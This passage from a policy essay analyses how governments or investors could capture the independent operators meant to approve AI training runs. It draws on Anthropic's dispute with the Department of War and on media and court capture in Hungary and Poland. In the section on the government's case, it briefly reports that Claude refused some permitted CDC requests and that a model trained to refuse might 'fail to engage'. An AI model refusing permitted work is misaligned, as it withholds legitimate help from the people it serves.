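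Economists disagree about whether a common investor makes rivals behave alike. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared shareholders raised American air fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and attributed the correlation to the market shares built into the measure of common ownership, rather than to ownership itself. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found that breakfast cereal prices fitted a model in which companies maximised their own profits better than one in which they also considered their shareholders' other holdings.

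Even if the higher estimate for air fares is right, it shows only that companies competed a little less hard, not that an investor could make two of them approve an unsafe training run. A passive stake is therefore a reason to look further, and the veto rights, supply contracts and future funding that come with it matter more than the percentage owned.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how hard it can be to judge such influence. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had no board seat. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. It is difficult to tell how much of the reversal was due to Microsoft and how much to the employees. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over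 OpenAI but did not control it, which seems fair.

The same questions apply to two operators with one funder. Suppose the agency and the university in country A each get 80% of their income from the finance ministry. If the ministry renews the money every year and can cut it without giving reasons, it is prudent to count them as having one controller. If the university instead received five years' money in advance, it could probably outlast a dispute over a single approval.

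The five-of-seven rule also helps such a funder, because silence counts as refusal. A ministry that wants to stop a run can bankrupt the university instead of making it obey. An operator must therefore be able to survive with staff who can still read and sign a report.

Agreement between operators is weak evidence that they share control. If two fully independent operators each reach the correct yes-or-no verdict 95% of the time, they will agree in 90.5% of cases, nearly always because both are right. A monitor that treated frequent agreement as a sign of capture would penalise operators for being accurate, and they might start to disagree just to appear independent.

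Shared mistakes are more informative. If independent, the same two operators should both be wrong in about one case in 400. If they are both wrong in one case in 30, something connects them, although the connection could be shared faulty data rather than a shared controller. An investigator would then compare their reasons and working papers, and check whether either had changed its view after a call from outside. Finding no shared mistakes is weaker evidence of independence, because a controller who wants only one false approval can let both operators judge honestly until that case arrives.

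## How one actor can bring several operators under control

Multichain's servers had a common administrator before the police arrived, and Crypto AG had hidden owners from 1970. An attacker can also gain control of operators that have no such tie, if it can threaten them all or offer each operator something that operator wants. Governments have the most ways to do this, and some apply to every operator in a country at once.

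### Orders, contracts, licences and threats

The fastest way to bring several operators under control is by legal order. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine and up to a year in prison. Each order goes to one company, but the president can issue many. In 2023 President Biden invoked the act to demand safety-test results from all developers of the largest AI models. An order creates a written record, and its recipient can usually challenge it in court. It is doubtful whether the act can force a company to change its product. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and no court seems to have decided whether limits on the use of an AI model count as such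 terms.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 reaches further, and outsiders can rarely see it in use. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The intelligence services could therefore approach every operator in the country (and perhaps its subsidiaries abroad) on the same day, and an operator that warned the others might be breaking the law. Some lawyers read the article as a statement of principle that gives the services no new powers, but an operator that relied on this reading would have to persuade a Chinese court to accept it.

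A government can give a wider range of orders after declaring an emergency. The Brennan Center, a law institute, has counted more than 120 powers that US presidents gain by declaring one.

A large customer can use its purchasing power to put pressure on every supplier that needs its business, though suppliers with enough other customers can refuse its terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). His memorandum was public, but what a customer offers or threatens in each negotiation usually stays private.

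A licensing authority can put pressure on everyone who needs its approval, such as the private regulators in Hadfield's proposal. Withdrawing a licence is a formal act that a court can review, but an authority can often get what it wants by attaching conditions to its approval. In June 2025, for example, the US government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel after obtaining a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

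Officials can also put informal pressure on a target they have no power over by threatening the companies it depends on. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers to drop it. According to the complaint, she privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other breaches of insurance law if they helped. She also published letters urging all the insurers and banks she supervised to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that such conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but in 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from a claim for damages. The alleged offer to Lloyd's reached only one company, but it was much harder to detect than the public letters,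 which reached the whole industry. The Department of Financial Services now also runs New York's registry of AI developers.

Whoever appoints and dismisses the heads of public bodies can remove many of them in a day, unless the law protects their terms. One evening in January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside federal departments. A judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. But she didn't reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. Whoever makes the appointments can also choose loyal successors as terms end, which attracts much less attention than mass dismissals.

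Anyone with enough money can buy a company, but each purchase usually takes months, and merger authorities may notice. This method doesn't work on public agencies. The advantage is that a buyer needs no further threats once it owns the company, and concealed ownership can last for decades, as it did at Crypto AG.

An attacker can combine several channels. In the seven-operator example, the government of country A could dismiss the head of its agency, cut the university's grant and threaten the company's public contracts. None of these measures would work on all three operators, but together they would be enough to block any approval.

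### Why operators give in one by one

A government that used these channels to punish every operator at once would have nobody left to do their work, so operators that refuse together may be able to make it back down. The political scientist Barry Weingast asked in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) why subjects who could stop a ruler this way so often fail to.

In Weingast's model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both resist. The ruler can therefore rob one group and leave the other alone, and the second group has little immediate reason to help. The groups may see that they would gain from defending each other in the long run, but they still have to agree on which acts justify resistance. He argues that constitutions and political pacts help by specifying those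 acts publicly and in advance. A published list of orders that all operators will refuse could serve the same purpose, although the model shows only that joint resistance can work, not that it will.

A hypothetical game with three operators shows how an attacker with few resources can break up such a group. Each operator either concedes to a demand or refuses it. An operator that concedes always loses 3 points, which represent harms such as lost reputation and customers. The loss from refusing is larger when fewer operators refuse, because the attacker can concentrate its punishment on one operator but must divide it among three.

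| Operators refusing | Cost to each that refuses | Cost to each that concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

If all three refuse, each loses 1. An operator that conceded alone would lose 3, so none has a reason to concede. If all three concede, each loses 3, and an operator that refused alone would lose 10, so this outcome is also stable. Which outcome occurs depends on what each operator expects the others to do.

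Suppose that all three operators expect to refuse, at a cost of 1 each, and the attacker privately offers one of them 2.1 to concede. The payment reduces that operator's cost of conceding from 3 to 0.9, so it accepts. Refusing would now cost each of the other two at least 5, even if they both refuse. Conceding would cost each of them 3 whatever the other does, so both concede without payment. The attacker therefore gains all three operators for 2.1.

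The two unpaid operators lose 4 between them, so they would have spent more than 2.1 to keep the first operator on their side if they had known about the offer in time. The attacker therefore does best to hide the offer until the first operator has signed, and then publicise the signature.

Economists found the same pattern in exclusive contracts. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, describes a dominant seller that wants to keep out a rival who needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If the seller signs enough customers to exclusive contracts, the rival stays out of the market and the remaining customers have to buy from the seller as well. A customer who expects the others to sign has little to lose by signing too, so the seller may have to pay customers almost nothing to sign. Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that the seller can succeed even when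 customers expect each other to refuse, if it can offer them different terms.

Segal (2003) generalised this to other contracts in which one party deals with many. When each signature makes the next party more willing to sign, the contracting party can offer the first enough to persuade it to sign even if nobody else does, the second enough to persuade it once the first has signed, and so on. In the game, the attacker would pay the first operator just over 2 and the other two nothing. If it had to make all three the same offer, it would have to pay just over 6 in total to break up a group determined to refuse. Requiring operators to publish any offer they receive, and attackers to offer every operator the same terms, would therefore help, though an attacker willing to break the law would be unlikely to comply.

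The operators could also agree that any operator that concedes owes the others a penalty. A penalty of 5 would raise the price of the first concession from just over 2 to just over 7. But such a pact may be illegal between competing companies. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. A joint refusal on safety grounds is a different case, but companies would probably hesitate to test its legality.

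Large American law firms faced something like this game in 2025, when President Trump issued orders that restricted several firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss settled by promising $40 million of free legal work. Its chairman told colleagues that he had hoped for support from other firms, but that some had tried to take its clients and lawyers instead. Eight more firms then made deals before any order named them. Four others sued, and all four won in the district courts. How much a firm loses by refusing alone depends heavily on whether courts will act, and the firms had to choose before they knew.

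### The dispute over military uses of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is the clearest case so far of an AI company refusing a government on its own. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

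That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

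On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He added that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Those vendors did not all sign the same terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard shortly before the ultimatum. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal. It published extracts from the contract, which allowed all lawful purposes but barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the contract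 applied the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Its contract is said to state that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful decisions.

OpenAI and Google therefore obtained wording on both subjects, but it leaves more to the law and the department than Anthropic's flat exclusions did. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. None of this proves that the other companies gave way like the operators in the game, who are assumed to prefer refusing. Nothing suggests that xAI wanted to refuse. OpenAI is a more plausible case, since its chief executive said the company shared Anthropic's limits, and he asked the department to offer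 every AI company the same terms.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The California order lists a dozen other federal bodies that began cutting off Claude, most of them within days. They included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as independent commissions.

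On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had written the main justification for one of the designations. On the morning of 4 March he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one in March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military technology during the war with Iran.

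On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation before her was unlawful under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert national security systems. Lin found no real evidence that Anthropic would do this, and she thought it significant that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before the designation. She accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she made her earlier injunction permanent, but rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and ruled for agencies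 that had taken no action or only interim steps.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review explains, the majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. It agreed that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent under the other law, because the two laws use different words. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so be limited to subversion or deception.

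The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions. The department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating, which is good evidence for this finding. But Michael's memorandum also said that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower measure. A disagreement over a military contract can explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but not why it would ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

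On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely, based on three cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

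### The government's case

Michael, Hegseth and other officials made two arguments that deserve to be taken seriously however the courts rule. One is about who should set military policy. A president answers to voters, and Congress can forbid a use of AI it considers dangerous, whereas a chief executive answers to shareholders or a board. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. If Anthropic could exclude lawful uses it considers unsafe, another supplier could exclude uses for worse reasons. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

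The other argument is about reliability. A soldier can ask a superior about an unclear rule, but a model trained to refuse something may refuse without asking, perhaps because it has misread the situation. The D.C. Circuit feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. If so, having to call would have been a serious burden in an emergency. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complained that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

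The evidence for the second argument is mixed. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The two exclusions in the contract were promises by the user, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. But training does affect what a model will do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but a test could miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

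These arguments justify buying from someone else, but they give much less support to barring a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### Replacing a supplier that refuses

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent the two uses. The department needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms, so in effect it faced a one-of-n rule, under which a use is blocked only if every supplier refuses. Competition among AI companies made the department less dependent on any one of them, but it also made each company's refusal less effective.

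Replacing Claude took time, however. The department gave itself 180 days to remove it, and the military kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. The delay gave Anthropic little leverage because it could not switch off the models it had already delivered, but it still had power over what it signed and what it trained next.

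In the five-of-seven example, a refusing operator has more power because the government of country A cannot simply ask an eighth organisation to approve the run. It could do so if it were able to expel a member and name the replacement. The rules for replacing members therefore matter as much as the size of the quorum, because a refusal only delays an attacker who controls those rules.

Anthropic also survived. It said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and Michael was still calling it a supply chain risk on television the next day. By the counterfactual test, Anthropic could refuse this department, at least while a court was blocking the wider bans. This is weak evidence that a small auditor could do the same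 if it gets most of its income from government contracts and could not pay lawyers for eight months.

A dispute over contract terms is not by itself capture, because a customer can insist on its terms and a supplier can decline them without either taking control of the other. OpenAI, Google and xAI were not captured merely by agreeing to supply an elected government for lawful purposes. Nor did the demand that Anthropic drop the two exclusions become an attempt at capture just because Anthropic argued that dropping them would undermine its founding purpose. By that standard, any company could make a customer's hard bargaining count as attempted capture by writing its own preferences into its mission statement.

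A better sign is whether the pressure goes beyond the deal in question. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and Trump's threat of criminal consequences would both have punished the company far beyond the loss of a customer, and both came after it had offered to help the department switch. Lin blocked the ban, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law leaves the government a tool that could reach many other companies. National Law Review points out that almost any software supplier could count as a risk under it, since most can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The cloud companies best placed to monitor AI training can do both, and several of them sell to the Department of War.

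## How political consolidation removes independence

An attacker who threatens or bribes operators has to approach each one, and any of them can refuse and warn the others. Political consolidation, in which formally separate institutions come under one leader, party or coalition, does not require approaching any of them. The winner of an election fills the posts that the law lets it fill, and operators that used to answer to different people now answer to the same leadership. Even if the new government wants nothing from them and does not know that they check AI, it can direct them all, and so can any later leader who inherits its powers.

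### From appointments to the definition of independence

Consolidation often begins with appointments. Even a government that respects every fixed term can gain considerable influence over an agency by filling seats as terms end. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. If the terms are evenly staggered, one ends about every 17 months, so a president fills roughly three of the five seats in four years. The new appointees can weaken the agency's independence without being corrupt, if they share the government's views or hope it will give them another job.

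Budgets and courts then determine what happens to people who still refuse. A ministry can leave a stubborn director in office but stop paying the staff who read her reports. She can sue if the law guarantees her funding or her term, as Anthropic sued the Department of War, but the threat of a lawsuit won't deter the government if it also chooses the judges.

Finally, a government can take over the bodies that decide who counts as independent. These include the competition authority that judges whether two companies have the same owner, the council that nominates judges, and the office that licenses auditors. Whoever controls such a body can certify obedient operators as independent and disqualify a stubborn one as biased or foreign-funded. The official record is then not much use to outsiders, because it will show every operator as properly certified.

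The order of the steps varies, and each may be lawful. Parliaments often reorganise agencies, and a government with a large enough majority can change the constitution first. The government also doesn't need to close any operator. People would notice a closure, and the closed operator could no longer sign anything.

### The seven operators counted again

Suppose that in the seven-operator example the executive of country A gains control of the country's three operators. It controls the agency through appointments, the university through its budget and the company through public contracts. Later, country B's two operators begin to follow A's lead, perhaps because B depends on A for its defence.

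| Situation | Separate controllers | Captures to force an approval | Captures to block one | Further captures A's executive needs to force one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven decide for themselves | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| A's executive controls its three | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B's two also follow A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The seven named operators and the five-of-seven rule stay the same throughout. The last column covers the case where A's executive is itself the attacker. Once it controls three operators, it needs only two of the other four. If each of those four has an independent 10% chance of capture, the probability of a forced approval is about 5.2%, compared with about 0.018% when all seven were independent and each had that same 10% chance.

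The operators that remain independent also lose influence. While A controls three operators, any three of the other four can still stop an approval. Once B's operators follow A, country C's operator and the international body cannot stop an approval even if both refuse.

### Why the party in power matters more than the branch

The usual defence against consolidation is to divide power between branches of government. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, expected the people in each branch to defend its powers against the others. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that politicians have little reason to care about their branch's power for its own sake. They care about policies and elections, and depend on their party for both. Branches therefore check each other much less when one party holds them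 all than when different parties do.

Levinson and Pildes expect little help from judges under unified government, because courts tend to uphold what a president does with Congress's approval or silent consent. They write, "Strongly independent judicial review may be possible only when least necessary" (quoted in NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*). The article also reports that one party has controlled the US government more often than not since 1832.

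Some well-known cases fit the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the 1975 Senate inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which happened when Democrats controlled Congress under a Republican president. The broader evidence is mixed. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted major congressional investigations since 1946 and found them about as common under unified government. Kriner and Schwartz (2008) counted investigative hearings more broadly and found more of them under divided government.

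Parties also quarrel internally. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson, 2023) argues that scholars who concentrate on fights between parties underestimate the fights within them. In 2021, for example, seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial, though too few for a conviction. Party control is therefore a good warning sign that two institutions may act together, but it does not prove that they will.

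*Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* (Gardbaum, 2017) extends the argument to parliamentary systems, where it may apply even more strongly. In 2014, Hungary's Fidesz party won about 45% of the vote but two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution.

This means an election can change how many separate controllers a group of AI operators has. If the president appoints the head of one operator and the legislature appoints the head of another, the two operators have separate controllers while different parties hold the two branches, but may not once one party holds both. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party tools such as the power to demand evidence. A similar rule could let the opposition appoint the head of country A's agency. An attacker would then need four captures to force an approval and two to block one, instead of three and one,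 even if A's executive controlled the company and the university.

### Hungary's media

Hungary is a good test of how consolidation works because it had many media outlets with many owners, and most of them stayed open. After Fidesz returned to power under Viktor Orbán in 2010, parliament elected a Media Council made up entirely of the party's nominees. According to the Euromedia Ownership Monitor, the council appointed the director-general of MTVA, a body founded in 2011 that runs state television, radio and the news agency MTI. Each appointee could choose the next, so the prime minister's office did not have to give newsrooms orders.

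With private media, the government mostly relied on money. According to Frognews' *Мадяр спира и преструктурира държавните медии в Унгария. Защо е задължително това?*, businessmen close to Fidesz bought outlets and replaced their editors, and state advertising went largely to pro-government outlets. RTL, a television channel that stayed independent, faced a punitive advertising tax in 2014, according to CEETV. The closure of the opposition daily Népszabadság in 2016, after its sale to an Austrian businessman, also played a part. The buyer's other Hungarian media holdings later passed to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán's, Daily News Hungary reports.

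In late 2018, the owners of hundreds of Hungarian newspapers, websites, radio stations and television channels handed them to a new foundation, KESMA, as "donations". The government declared the merger of "strategic national importance", which exempted it from review by the competition authority, the body best placed to find that the outlets now had one controller. In 2020 the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz-led parliaments had elected, rejected a challenge to the exemption.

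The best evidence on content predates KESMA. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), the economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied what happened when Hungarian outlets changed owners or their owners fell out with the government. Outlets connected to the government received far more state advertising and reported less on its corruption scandals. Both patterns shifted when the connections did, so ordinary market forces are unlikely to explain them.

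The evidence for later years is thinner. Public media invited opposition representatives only 18 times between 2018 and 2022, according to a count by the news site Telex that Ara cites. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor rates newsroom autonomy in the state-linked media as low, but warns that journalists there usually refuse to speak to researchers. One estimate in Dziennik.pl's *Peter Magyar bierze się za media publiczne na Węgrzech. Mocna zapowiedź* puts 80% of the market under direct or indirect government control. UNN's *Viktor Orbán's media empire crumbles following his election defeat* notes that Orbán's government denied pressuring the media.

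Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, and the system began to break up within weeks. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, staff at MTI revolted against their news director and demanded impartiality, while the main private channel, TV2, dismissed its news director and took its two best-known presenters off the air. Átlátszó's *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz’s Media Empire Is Shrinking* reports that Mediaworks, the largest publisher in KESMA, made mass layoffs as it lost public money. The timing suggests that many people had complied for the sake of money and jobs, and that they had too much to lose by refusing while Orbán looked likely to stay.

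Rebuilding independence is slower. Magyar said he would suspend state news until somebody could guarantee its objectivity. In June his government proposed a law to abolish MTVA, make MTI independent and create new supervisory bodies, according to Pester Lloyd's *Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026). In August, Press.pl's *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie* found progress nearly as slow as in Poland. With nearly all votes counted, Tisza had won 136 of the 199 seats (Lupa.cz's *Nový maďarský premiér hodlá pozastavit zpravodajství státních médií*), so it can rewrite the rules alone, as Fidesz did. If Tisza also chooses all the new supervisors, their independence will depend on whether it refrains from controlling them.

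Orbán's defeat also shows a limit of consolidation. RTL, Telex and the investigative site Direkt36 kept large audiences and exposed a series of corruption scandals before the vote, according to bne IntelliNews' *After Orbán, can Hungary reclaim its media?*. A single outlet can make a scandal public, but it takes three refusals to stop an approval under the five-of-seven rule. The two operators still independent at the end of the example could not block a dangerous training run, but they could publish their reasons for refusing if their rules allowed it.

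### Poland's courts and the difficulty of reversal

A government can weaken the independence of the courts without a majority large enough to change the constitution, as Poland's did after the Law and Justice party took power in 2015. The party refused to seat three judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and filled their places with its own choices. In 2017 it gave the lower house of parliament the power, previously held by judges, to choose the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates all new judges. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the reformed council was not sufficiently independent of politicians.

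Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition replaced it but lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. In 2024 the coalition passed bills to reform the council and the tribunal. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, referred both to the Constitutional Tribunal, where majorities led by that party had chosen every judge. The tribunal could therefore rule on a bill meant to restore its own independence. Neither bill was in force when Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had also backed, succeeded Duda in August 2025.

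By then the reformed council had nominated more than 2,000 judges. Cancelling all their appointments would have cast doubt on an enormous number of verdicts, and parliament would again have been removing judges in bulk. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in 2024 against cancelling the appointments by statute without some assessment of the judges. Meanwhile, Tusk's government stopped publishing the tribunal's judgments in the official journal. It had a serious legal argument for this, but a government that decides which courts to recognise also weakens a check on its own power.

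Consolidation is hard to reverse because one election can be enough to fill the posts, but reversing it may require winning every office that can block the changes. This could be worse for AI operators, because a new government could replace the operators' heads but could not recall a model the operators had wrongly approved.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

In the United States, the Supreme Court has changed the law on who can dismiss the heads of federal agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

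On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 precedent that Congress relied on when it created many other agencies. The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, found no evidence that the founders had adopted a general rule of removal at will, and argued that Congress had considered independence central when it set up these agencies.

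The ruling leaves the FTC's name, seats and powers unchanged, but it weakens commissioners' ability to refuse a president's order. A commissioner who refused could previously expect to serve out her term, but now the president can dismiss her the same day.

In practice, the protection had weakened before the final judgment. The court had already issued emergency orders allowing Trump to dismiss members of other agencies, including the National Labor Relations Board, while the lawsuits continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An investigator who waited for the final judgment would have noticed the change late.

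The ruling's effect on a quorum depends on the quorum's other members. If country A were the United States, the ruling would cover its agency but not its company or university. One agency under the president is still one controller, so the minimum capture number would stay the same. But two federal agencies in a quorum would count as one controller instead of two, because the president could dismiss the heads of both. The ruling doesn't cover state bodies such as New York's DIGIT office.

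The details also affect which operators the United States could create. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform Congress, so an office that audits AI developers and reports to Congress might be able to have leaders whom the president cannot dismiss at will. An office that can forbid a training run would probably be exercising executive power. If so, the president could dismiss its head, even one chosen by the opposition.

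The court did not give the president everything he wanted. It left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a special case. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, it kept the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office for now, because the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her, according to the National Constitution Center. Roberts wrote both majority opinions. The vote in Cook was five to four, so the ruling offers limited reassurance, but it counts against the idea that judges stop checking a president once his party controls Congress.

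### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump would name somebody to oversee it. Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force includes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

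Organisations coordinate when they choose to act together and each remains free to act separately. A person or body controls them when it can impose a result on one that disagrees. Coordination and control can look identical from outside for years, because the difference appears only when an organisation wants to leave the arrangement.

By this standard, the accord is coordination. No company gave the government a vote on its decisions, and Anthropic signed while it was still fighting the Department of War in court. The promised audits could make it easier for outsiders to challenge a company. The accord would become a means of control if a company that withdrew lost federal contracts, or if the person overseeing the accord could choose every company's auditor. If all six companies hired the same auditor, an attacker who captured that firm could influence all six companies' safety reports.

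The Super Intelligence Force also has a task that requires coordination, since federal departments can easily make conflicting demands on AI companies. Trump's announcement did not give it power to direct the FTC. But Ferguson now sits on a body that reports to the president. Trump could dismiss him at will even without the task force, because Trump v. Slaughter settled that question in June. The task force gives the White House a regular place to tell Ferguson what it wants, alongside an official whose department buys AI from the companies the FTC regulates. It would be strong evidence of control if the FTC dropped or opened a case on White House instructions, or if Trump dismissed a member for objecting.

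### Is elected control capture at all?

Roberts would answer that a president who directs the FTC is doing his job, because voters can judge a president but cannot vote out a commissioner. When power is spread over many officials, each can blame the others. As he put it, "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." He added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

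These are good arguments about who should make policy, and the point about Congress is a useful warning against treating every agency outside the president's control as independent. Agencies can also be lazy, biased or too close to the industry they regulate, and someone must be able to correct them. Capture requires making an operator act against its stated purpose, such as ordering an agency to approve a training run that it has found unsafe under its own rules. An elected government that lawfully and publicly appoints a stricter or more lenient regulator has not done this.

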